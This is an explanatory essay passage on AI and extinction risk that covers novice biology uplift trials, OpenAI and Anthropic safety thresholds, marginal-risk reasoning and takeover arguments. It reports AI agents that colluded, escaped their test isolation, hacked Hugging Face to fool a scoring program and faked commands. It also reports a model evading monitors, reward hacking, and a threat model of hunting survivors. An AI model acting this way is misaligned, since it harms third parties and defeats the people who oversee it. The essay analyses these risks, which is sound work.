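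A larger set of desk tests gave similar results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it on eight sets of biology problems. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the best out of them or when to trust them. None of these tasks tested the laboratory work needed to make a pathogen.

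### The trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

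For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They knew the goal of each task but got no instructions for reaching it. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no AI (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. On one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, so the 69% on its own would overstate how much AI helped beginners.

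So few people completed the core sequence that Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the success rate, although the estimated probability of at least some benefit was about 86%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

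The low completion rates also mean the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected AI to raise completion of the core sequence from about 19% to 40%. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The trial is good evidence against a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a modest one. The AI group did get further through the work, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and some of its members might have finished with more time.

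Unlike real attackers, the trial's participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. This probably made the work easier for both groups, but it also removed steps where AI might have helped.

### What it leaves open about newer models

Four leading AI models came out while the trial was running. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recommends a new trial every six months. The first cost $1.9 million, but the researcher thinks the shortage of people able to run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

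Whether newer models would help more depends on why the old ones helped so little. One explanation is that laboratory work takes practical skill that people can't learn from text. This would be consistent with participants in both groups rating YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice, which better models could correct.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat records and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They looked at a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer before one of the core tasks. The trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination and method in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded. Many participants had a plan that could not have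 worked however carefully they carried it out, so a lack of practical skill may have stopped fewer people than the original figures suggested.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a poor defence, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Both are good reasons to expect more uplift from newer models, but neither is a measurement of it. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

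The companies' own tests are more recent, but they mostly measure written plans. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, reports that a 2024 Anthropic trial found no evidence that its model Claude helped people with basic biology procedures. In a later test, people had up to two days to plan how to obtain biological weapons. Those who used Claude 4 models without the normal safeguards scored higher and made fewer important mistakes than those with only the internet. Anthropic responded by adding stronger safeguards.

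A 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, did better still. *Section 2* of an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model says that people who used it to write a virology protocol made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for users of an earlier model, Opus 4.6. But users of the still older Opus 4.5 made 5.6, so progress has not been steady. These figures only compare AI models with each other, so they can't show how much the models helped compared with having no AI. Nobody produced a complete protocol. *CB Threat Models* reports that in another trial, about a catastrophic attack, expert graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out.

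The METR author notes that the laboratory trial covered only novices, and that testing whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be much harder. The lack of evidence about experts matters more for extinction, because they are the people most likely to make a worse pathogen. OpenAI has begun testing how much of a simulated laboratory workflow one of its models can carry out by itself on harmless organisms (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). If machines can eventually do the physical work too, beginners' lack of laboratory skill will no longer be a safeguard.

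### From uplift to outbreaks

Even if we knew the uplift precisely, we would not know how much AI raises the risk of an attack. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate that increase in risk. Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, the median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, about five times the true figure. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off.

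The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the results. Parry and colleagues then asked what their estimate would be if a future trial found that 25% of people with AI completed the sequence, against 5% without it. The median rose to 0.7%, roughly double the first estimate.

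This response is sensible. The estimate includes accidents and attacks by trained people, which would barely change if novices became more capable, and a novice who can do the laboratory work still has to want to hurt people and avoid getting caught. The numbers are only opinions, and an outbreak of that size is very far from extinction, but they do show why nobody should multiply extinction risk by an uplift figure.

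### What AI may do for defence

Better vaccines and earlier detection would protect people against natural and accidental outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. By improving both, AI could save many lives even if it had no effect on the risk from attackers. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

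Defenders are also working on detection and on screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check requests for dangerous sequences. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* lists a start-up that claims its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. It also lists new American rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to which biosecurity experts gave qualified praise. AI might also help trace an attack to its source, which could deter a government that hopes to stay anonymous.

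Attackers can use some of the same abilities. *Section 2* reports that Claude Mythos Preview could design DNA sequences that would work, or ones that would get past screening, but could not reliably design sequences that did both. A biodefence commission quoted by Homeland Security News Wire warns that AI might design agents that existing attribution methods cannot trace. According to Hindustan Times, RAND advises combining several layers of protection because no single safeguard can stop everyone.

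AI companies can also restrict what their models help with. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models says that the version for general use has safeguards against certain high-risk biology tasks. Such safeguards are improving. UK AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get around those of one model and over seven hours for another released six months later, though the institute has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. It also estimates that models anyone can download and modify trail the best private ones by only four to eight months. Safeguards on the best models may therefore help mostly by giving vaccines, detection and screening time to improve.

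The evidence on how much AI helps defenders is weaker than the evidence on how much it helps attackers. Much of the evidence on defence consists of budgets, new rules and developers' claims. A fair comparison would need trials that measure how much faster defenders detect or contain an outbreak with AI than without it.

### Attempts times success

Suppose that without AI there are ten attempts a year to start a pandemic, each with a 0.1% chance of success. These numbers and the changes in the table are invented.

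| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected pandemics per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| AI doubles attempts | 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| AI also improves defence | 20 | 0.05% | 0.01 |

If AI doubles the number of attempts and nothing else changes, the expected number of pandemics doubles. If AI also improves defences enough to halve each attempt's chance of success, the expected number returns to 0.01. A police force that counted only plots, or a health ministry that studied only defences, would report a real change but miss that the expected number of pandemics had stayed the same.

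Suppose that three in a hundred such pandemics would kill everyone. Without AI, we would expect one such pandemic over a century, so the extinction risk would be about 3%, the baseline used earlier. Doubling the attempts alone would raise the risk to about 6%, and the better defences would bring it back to 3%.

Better defences fully cancel out the extra attempts only if they arrive in time. If attempts double now but the defences take ten years to arrive, the expected number of pandemics rises by 0.01 a year, or 0.1 over the decade. That adds about 0.3 percentage points to the extinction risk, and defences that only return the rate to its old level would not offset this increase.

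The average chance of success can also conceal large differences between the people making the attempts. Suppose that nine of the original ten attempts come from novices, each with a 0.01% chance of success, and one comes from a skilled group with a 0.91% chance. The total is still 0.01 pandemics a year. Doubling the number of attempts by novices raises that total by only 9%, while doubling the skilled group's chance of success raises it by 91%. A trial of novices could therefore miss most of the danger if it finds little uplift, or exaggerate the danger if it finds a lot.

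Both calculations assume that AI doesn't make the pathogen more dangerous. If AI also doubled the chance that a successful attack kills everyone, from 3% to 6%, extinction risk would be twice its original level even if the number of pandemics returned to its old level. To offset that too, defenders would have to halve the chance that an attack succeeds again, to 0.025%.

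## Company safety rules that separate existing from new pathways to harm

OpenAI distinguishes existing from new routes to harm in the rules it uses to decide whether to release a model. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if its abilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". It is Critical if they create a real chance of severe harm through a "qualitatively new threat vector" that has no close precedent. OpenAI's announcement of the rules, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes High abilities as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and Critical abilities as introducing unprecedented new ones.

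OpenAI's obligations depend on the level. It must protect a High model against theft during development, and before release it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Until the company has worked out which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, it must halt further development.

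OpenAI now defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of its rules, the *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023, explicitly included existential risk among the catastrophes it covered. Extinction would also meet the newer definition, but so would a disaster that killed 8,000 people, about a millionth as many. A model can therefore reach the Critical level without adding noticeably to the risk of extinction.

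### What OpenAI counts as new

OpenAI currently sets thresholds for three kinds of ability.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices create known threats | Helps experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or plans and carries out novel attacks when given only a broad goal |
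| Self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

To make this list, a risk has to be "net new", among other criteria. OpenAI means that people could not bring about the outcome with the tools of, say, 2021 and no access to leading AI. An outcome also counts as net new if it used to be possible only on a smaller scale, at a higher cost or for a different kind of attacker. This makes the criterion compatible with the definition of High, which is about existing pathways. For example, a state laboratory could make a known pathogen in 2021 but a novice could not, so a novice's ability to make one would be net new even though the pathway is old.

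The Critical level also mixes different kinds of novelty. A disease unlike any that exists could be a new route to extinction in the sense used here. But a machine that makes a regulated pathogen without human help is also Critical, even though the pathogen and its effects may be well known. Fully automated AI research is Critical too, though it would not kill anyone directly. OpenAI worries that new abilities and risks would appear faster than it could detect and control them, which makes self-improvement closer to a risk factor than a route.

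Anthropic similarly separates non-novel chemical and biological weapons, covered by its CB-1 threshold, from novel ones, covered by CB-2. CB-2 matters more for extinction because a known disease is unlikely to kill everyone. The laboratory trial with 153 novices therefore provides evidence about CB-1 and OpenAI's High level, but almost none about CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical level.

It is hard to test whether a model could help create something that doesn't exist yet. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model it released that September, describes one attempt. Researchers had let viruses that infect bacteria evolve in a laboratory, and the model had to predict how they would change. OpenAI set an error score of 9.40 or lower as a warning sign, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 13.13, which is above the warning range. This is mildly reassuring,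 but OpenAI admits that the threshold was difficult to set, and the viruses are harmless to people.

A test that OpenAI has since retired shows how such measurements can go wrong. The model had to work out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. It was not supposed to know that only one would, but some interim versions of Astra guessed this because a variable name in the test software contained "single_true".

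### Astra reaches Critical

Cybersecurity was the first area in which OpenAI thought one of its models had reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It had rated earlier models, including Astra's predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was Critical, and it began releasing the model two days later.

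Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI still judged Astra by the April 2025 thresholds, and its September announcement linked to that version, even though the company had expected in 2025 to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench was weaker evidence than it first appeared. The test measures whether a model can turn known flaws in the software that runs code on web pages into working attacks, and Astra's training data may have included some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it recalled.

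OpenAI therefore built a similar test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so haven't fixed.

The strongest evidence came from laboratory attacks on widely used software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. Human experts monitored safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections, though the experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra then needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it started with an ordinary user account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

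Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These failures cast doubt on whether Astra meets OpenAI's threshold, which requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", although Irregular may have meant something stricter by "hardened" than OpenAI did. Still, one browser and one operating system are weak evidence for "many", and OpenAI's decision seems to reflect sensible caution more than a clear finding.

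### A new pathway or a stronger old one?

The evidence shows that Astra strengthens an existing pathway for human attackers. Skilled people have been finding unknown flaws and combining them into attacks for decades. Astra can do much of this work without them, and Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol. That could lead to many more attacks by people who could not previously afford them. To show that Astra also opened a new route, OpenAI would need evidence that it could do something no team of human experts could. The published cyber results compare Astra mainly with its predecessor, and the tests did not include a team of human experts.

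The worst cases OpenAI considered are also familiar kinds of harm. They include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of power stations or other infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. Any of these might kill people, and a long power failure could kill a great many, but none includes anything that would kill the last survivors. Cyberattacks could contribute to extinction mainly by making another disaster worse or by helping an AI system escape human control.

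OpenAI also prepared for the possibility that Astra would do harm no user had asked for. It had good reason to, because in July 2026 some of its other agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. A system that picks its own target and attacks it is much more plausibly a new pathway than a tool that helps a criminal. But the danger from such a system depends on what it tends to do as well as what it can do, and the Critical threshold measures only ability.

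OpenAI tested this tendency separately. It simulated the test from the July incident, using the hardest tasks, to see whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI warned in a later correction to its safety report that an absence of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable elsewhere. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitoring systems when researchers told it to try. Astra may therefore be less inclined to misbehave than its predecessor but harder to catch if it does.

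### What the rule changed

Once OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical, it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It moved work into isolated environments and monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The new level does not explain all of these delays, because OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in response to the Hugging Face incident.

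OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. The rule didn't strictly require it to, because the obligation to halt ends once the company has specified adequate safeguards, and the company decides what is adequate. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had argued that the rules amount to little of a commitment because they generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The Astra case supports this complaint. The delays were expensive, but an outsider could not have predicted their length from the written rule.

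At release, OpenAI restricted who could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It first gave access to a small group of testers and planned to extend it through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of tasks that involved building a working demonstration of an attack, while the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. So if the safeguards work, most users will not get the abilities that made Astra Critical.

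The restrictions also harm safety by hindering defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the restrictions will prevent some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Defenders often need to demonstrate an attack to know which flaws are urgent. OpenAI has not published an estimate of the net effect, which would be the number of attacks the restrictions stop minus the number that defenders fail to prevent because of them.

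OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was training its leading models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before each new stage of use. It had also held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Marginal risk and the rising comparison point

A company can defend a dangerous release by arguing that people could do the same harm anyway. The relevant quantity is the *marginal risk*, the net harm a release adds beyond what people could do with the tools available just before it.

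A single company is often right to ask whether its model would add to the help attackers can already get. If anyone can download a model that gives a certain kind of help, a company prevents very little harm by refusing to offer the same help. Refusing may even cause harm if defenders would have used the company's model more than attackers would have.

The difficulty is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. As an invented example, suppose the yearly risk of some severe harm is 1% and five models come out in turn, each raising the existing risk by a tenth.

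| After release | Yearly risk | Increase over previous release | Increase over start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1.21% | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 1.33% | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |

Suppose a rule forbids any release that raises the risk by more than 15%. All five models pass if companies compare each with the one before, but the second already fails if they compare it with the starting point. The result is similar if each release adds a tenth of the original risk, or 0.1 percentage points. The fifth release then looks even less harmful than the first, because it raises the risk by only about 7%, from 1.4% to 1.5%.

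Each company in this example can honestly and correctly report a small increase, but no company ever decides whether the total increase of 61% is acceptable. A government could decide that if it kept the original starting point as its baseline.

The table assumes that releases only increase the risk, but defenders can use new models too. After its tests, OpenAI had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it found, and passed the findings to the software's maintainers. If attackers used each new model to raise the risk by 10% and defenders then used it to cut the risk by 10%, the risk after five releases would be 1% × (1.1 × 0.9)⁵, or about 0.95%, slightly below where it started. Measuring from a fixed starting point would also reveal this improvement, while comparing each model with the previous one would show five changes of about 1% each, which are too small to measure reliably.

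OpenAI uses both kinds of comparison. Its High threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021, and its self-improvement thresholds use the pace of research in 2024 as a baseline. These baselines don't rise when a competitor releases something, but they gradually stop reflecting the choice the company faces. By late 2026, a novice whom OpenAI turned away could use other companies' models instead of the tools of 2021.

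OpenAI uses the moving comparison when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with a critical level of risk if a rival had already released a similar one. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system without comparable safeguards, publicly admit that it is lowering its own requirements, judge that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by saying that the safeguards were good enough, and did not rely on this exception.

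If every company followed the condition about stronger safeguards, it would prevent the worst kind of race, in which two rivals keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain the more careful of the two. But a single company that ignored the rule could lower the standard for everyone else, since the others could then relax their safeguards to just above its level. "Overall risk" would also already include the careless company's release, so each of the others might correctly judge that it was adding little risk.

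The argument that a similar system already exists also works much better for misuse than for AI systems that do harm on their own. An attacker who has one capable model gains little from a second that is no better, but two systems can each go wrong separately. If each had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster that nobody intended, releasing both would make the total chance 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The second system would nearly double the risk even if it could do nothing that the first could not.

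## Takeover by misaligned AI: what is new about this route

*Misaligned AI* is AI that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. In the worst case, such a system could take control from people and kill them all. The argument that this might happen has five steps. Developers build highly capable systems, some of these systems pursue unintended aims, they gain the means to act on those aims, people fail to stop them, and every human dies. As with nuclear war, the probability of the route is a product:

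P(route) = P(capable systems) × P(unintended aims) × P(means to act) × P(people fail to stop them) × P(no survivors)

With invented values of 80% for the first factor and 50% for each of the other four, the product is 5%, which matches the takeover risk in the earlier example of harmful AI. If better training halved the chance of unintended aims, and better monitoring cut the chance of people failing to stop the systems from 50% to 20%, the product would be 1%, as in the example of protective AI. Someone can reach a figure like 5% without being confident of every step. But one very improbable step would make the whole route improbable, and the last step has the least evidence.

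### Capable systems with unintended aims

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give several reasons to expect highly capable systems. Models have improved predictably as developers used more computing power, a great deal of money and talent is going into further progress, and AI may increasingly help improve itself. They also argue that the danger may not require *superintelligence*, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Millions of systems with roughly human abilities might be enough if people had put them in charge of much of the economy and many weapons.

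There is good evidence that AI systems sometimes pursue unintended aims, at least on a small scale. For example, a program learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers did not want.

The boat did no harm, and the case that a misaligned AI might take over depends on a further argument, known as *instrumental convergence*. Most aims are easier to achieve with more money and computing power and less interference, so a capable system would have a reason to seek power almost whatever its final aim was.

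The argument from instrumental convergence is weaker than it sounds. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that the case for takeover needs a strong version of this argument, but a leading mathematical result defines power only as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A system could seek that kind of power in order to benefit humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that such results describe ideal decision-makers in simplified environments, and a trained system may not behave like one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers the objection that a very capable system might find more direct ways to reach its goal than gathering power. It accepts that such objections have some merit, but argues that moderate power probably would not serve such a system as well as enormous power.

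*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 evidence review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Since then, AI agents have provided much better evidence about the early steps toward a takeover.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work on its own task, without contacting the others or using the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found a way to message each other and reach the internet through a shared software service.

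*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) gives the personal view of an investigator in an independent inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents communicated with each other, and 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face. In less than a week they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. They had found a trick that gave them the answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got the answers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about that program so they could fool it. They were wrong about the check, so the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Many agents kept trying riskier methods instead of giving up.

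The attack is evidence for the second and third steps of the argument. The agents pursued an unintended aim together for days, and some left their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, though on a small scale. The agents gained full control of a Hugging Face server and, later, of one of OpenAI's own research systems. They also experimented with concealment, and in about 7% of the records that Cotra and the other investigators studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another.

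The evidence on whether people can stop such systems is mixed. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the messages' significance. An alert on 19 July, a week after the main break-in, finally led OpenAI to the agents, and it began shutting down the tests. But OpenAI had deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards for the test. The agents also tried to deceive the scoring program but made little effort to deceive human investigators, though Cotra thinks they easily could have.

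OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Cotra wrote that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company within another six months. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its work. If governments and armies depended on the same systems by then, the agents might be able to seize power by force.

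Readers asked how the agents would kill everyone, and their suggestions ranged from a biological weapon to a sudden robot coup. One concluded that it would probably involve nuclear weapons. The question is a good one, because the attack showed what the agents could do to computers but provided no evidence about whether AI could kill everyone.

### Other incidents

Reports of other incidents followed the July attack. In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. In September, Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth case of an Anthropic model entering another organisation's systems without permission. Later that month, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that AI companies were investigating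 tens of thousands of security incidents.

California sued OpenAI in November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. No court has tested the allegations, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks.

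In one of the alleged incidents, on 20 September, an agent escaped its restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. The delay did not matter in this case, but it might if people needed to stop a more capable system.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the whole internet, using a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be a disaster but far less severe than human extinction.

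People can also easily mistake ordinary computer failures for rogue AI. When computer failures hit American airlines, banks and Microsoft in November, the Secretary of Homeland Security said a contact in the technology industry believed superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

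### Four ways the argument could fail

Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity could survive, and describe four "survival stories". In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone ever to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans it. If neither happens, we might still survive through alignment, where the systems' goals give them no reason to destroy us, or through oversight, where people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

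Each story faces its own difficulty. Money, talent and steady progress make capable systems seem likely, which counts against a technical plateau. A ban would need worldwide agreement among rivals who each stand to gain by continuing to develop AI. Indifference to humanity would be enough for alignment, but AI systems may compete with people for scarce resources or resist human control. Developers would also have little use for systems that ignored us, so they would keep building ones that did not. Oversight depends on fallible people and switches, and would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years. Successful oversight would also encourage developers to build more powerful systems.

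Cappelen and colleagues suggest that accidents might lead to a ban on powerful AI if AI clearly caused them and developers could not easily have prevented them by adjusting the system. The July attack meets the first condition but probably not the second. OpenAI could point to better isolation, closer monitoring and changes in training as fixes, and it went on building more capable models. By this reasoning, even alarming accidents are unlikely to lead to a ban if they look fixable.

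The four stories also give a way to estimate the risk. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the product of their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier stories have failed. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this risk using the opinions of several imaginary people. The middle columns below show the chance that each story succeeds.

| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
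|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist reaches a total that looks implausibly low by being 90% sure of each story, even after all the earlier ones have failed. That confidence is especially hard to justify for oversight, because if alignment has failed, the systems may be trying to avoid detection.

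The moderate optimist's 6.25% is no more reliable. Someone who gives every story a 50% chance for lack of a better estimate will get 25% with two stories and about 3% with five, so the result depends on how many stories they happened to list.

These totals are also not extinction probabilities. Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. Their totals also cover a few thousand years, rather than the century used in the earlier examples. To get a probability of extinction, we would need to multiply their totals by the chance that nobody survives if humanity is destroyed in this sense. None of the four stories covers that step, because it comes after AI has already won.

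### Why a planner is especially dangerous

Like the RAND team, Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people are dispersed and adaptable, so the last step needs its own argument. If Q is the chance that humanity avoids extinction once a dangerous process F is under way, then:

P(extinction | F) = 1 − Q

Accidents and wars usually leave Q high because they aren't aimed at the people they miss. Wars end, and epidemics run out of people to infect. An AI system that planned to kill everyone could look for survivors and try another method.

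An AI system that pursued the survivors of a catastrophe could make extinction much more likely. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 100 isolated groups survive and that each independently has a 95% chance of dying out afterwards. The chance that they all die out is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If an AI system pursued the groups and raised each one's chance of dying out to 99.9%, the chance that they all died out would be 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

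To cause human extinction, a misaligned AI would need good plans and the ability to keep power stations, factories and machines running for years without human help, an ability that RAND identified as one of the requirements. It would also need a reason to kill everyone, since a few thousand people on remote islands might be no threat to it unless it expected them to attack its equipment or build a rival.

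A system might also kill the survivors without hunting them. If its aims required most of the Earth's land or a different atmosphere, it could destroy the conditions people need to live, much as people have done to other species.

Takeover does not guarantee extinction. Cappelen and colleagues imagine AI that seizes control of the Earth but leaves humans in a kind of wildlife refuge, or that runs the government and otherwise lets people flourish. People could also lose control gradually, without a seizure of power. Humanity survives in all these cases, though perhaps not in a future we would want.

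### The objection that AI needs us

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, accept that a superintelligent system could cause extinction but think it extremely unlikely. They reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction, and many of the species that died out were probably more intelligent than plants.

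This is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence alone decides which species survive, but it doesn't suggest that AI is safe. The plants killed off other species by changing the environment, without any plan or hostility. A powerful AI system might do the same, with far more control over what it changed.

Richards and colleagues say that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, hunting it or changing the environment, and that none of these applies to current AI. People supply AI's energy, chips and networks. A superintelligent system would presumably recognise this and try to preserve us, as we have reason to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen.

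This is the strongest of their arguments, and for now it makes deliberate extinction by AI very unlikely. It has three limits. An AI system would depend on people only until machines can do the necessary work. Even before then, it might need some people but not all eight billion. The argument also assumes the system cares about its own survival. Some agents in the July attack volunteered for experiments that ended their own runs early, because the results would help the others. That is very different from a superintelligence destroying its own power supply, but it suggests that we can't take self-preservation for granted.

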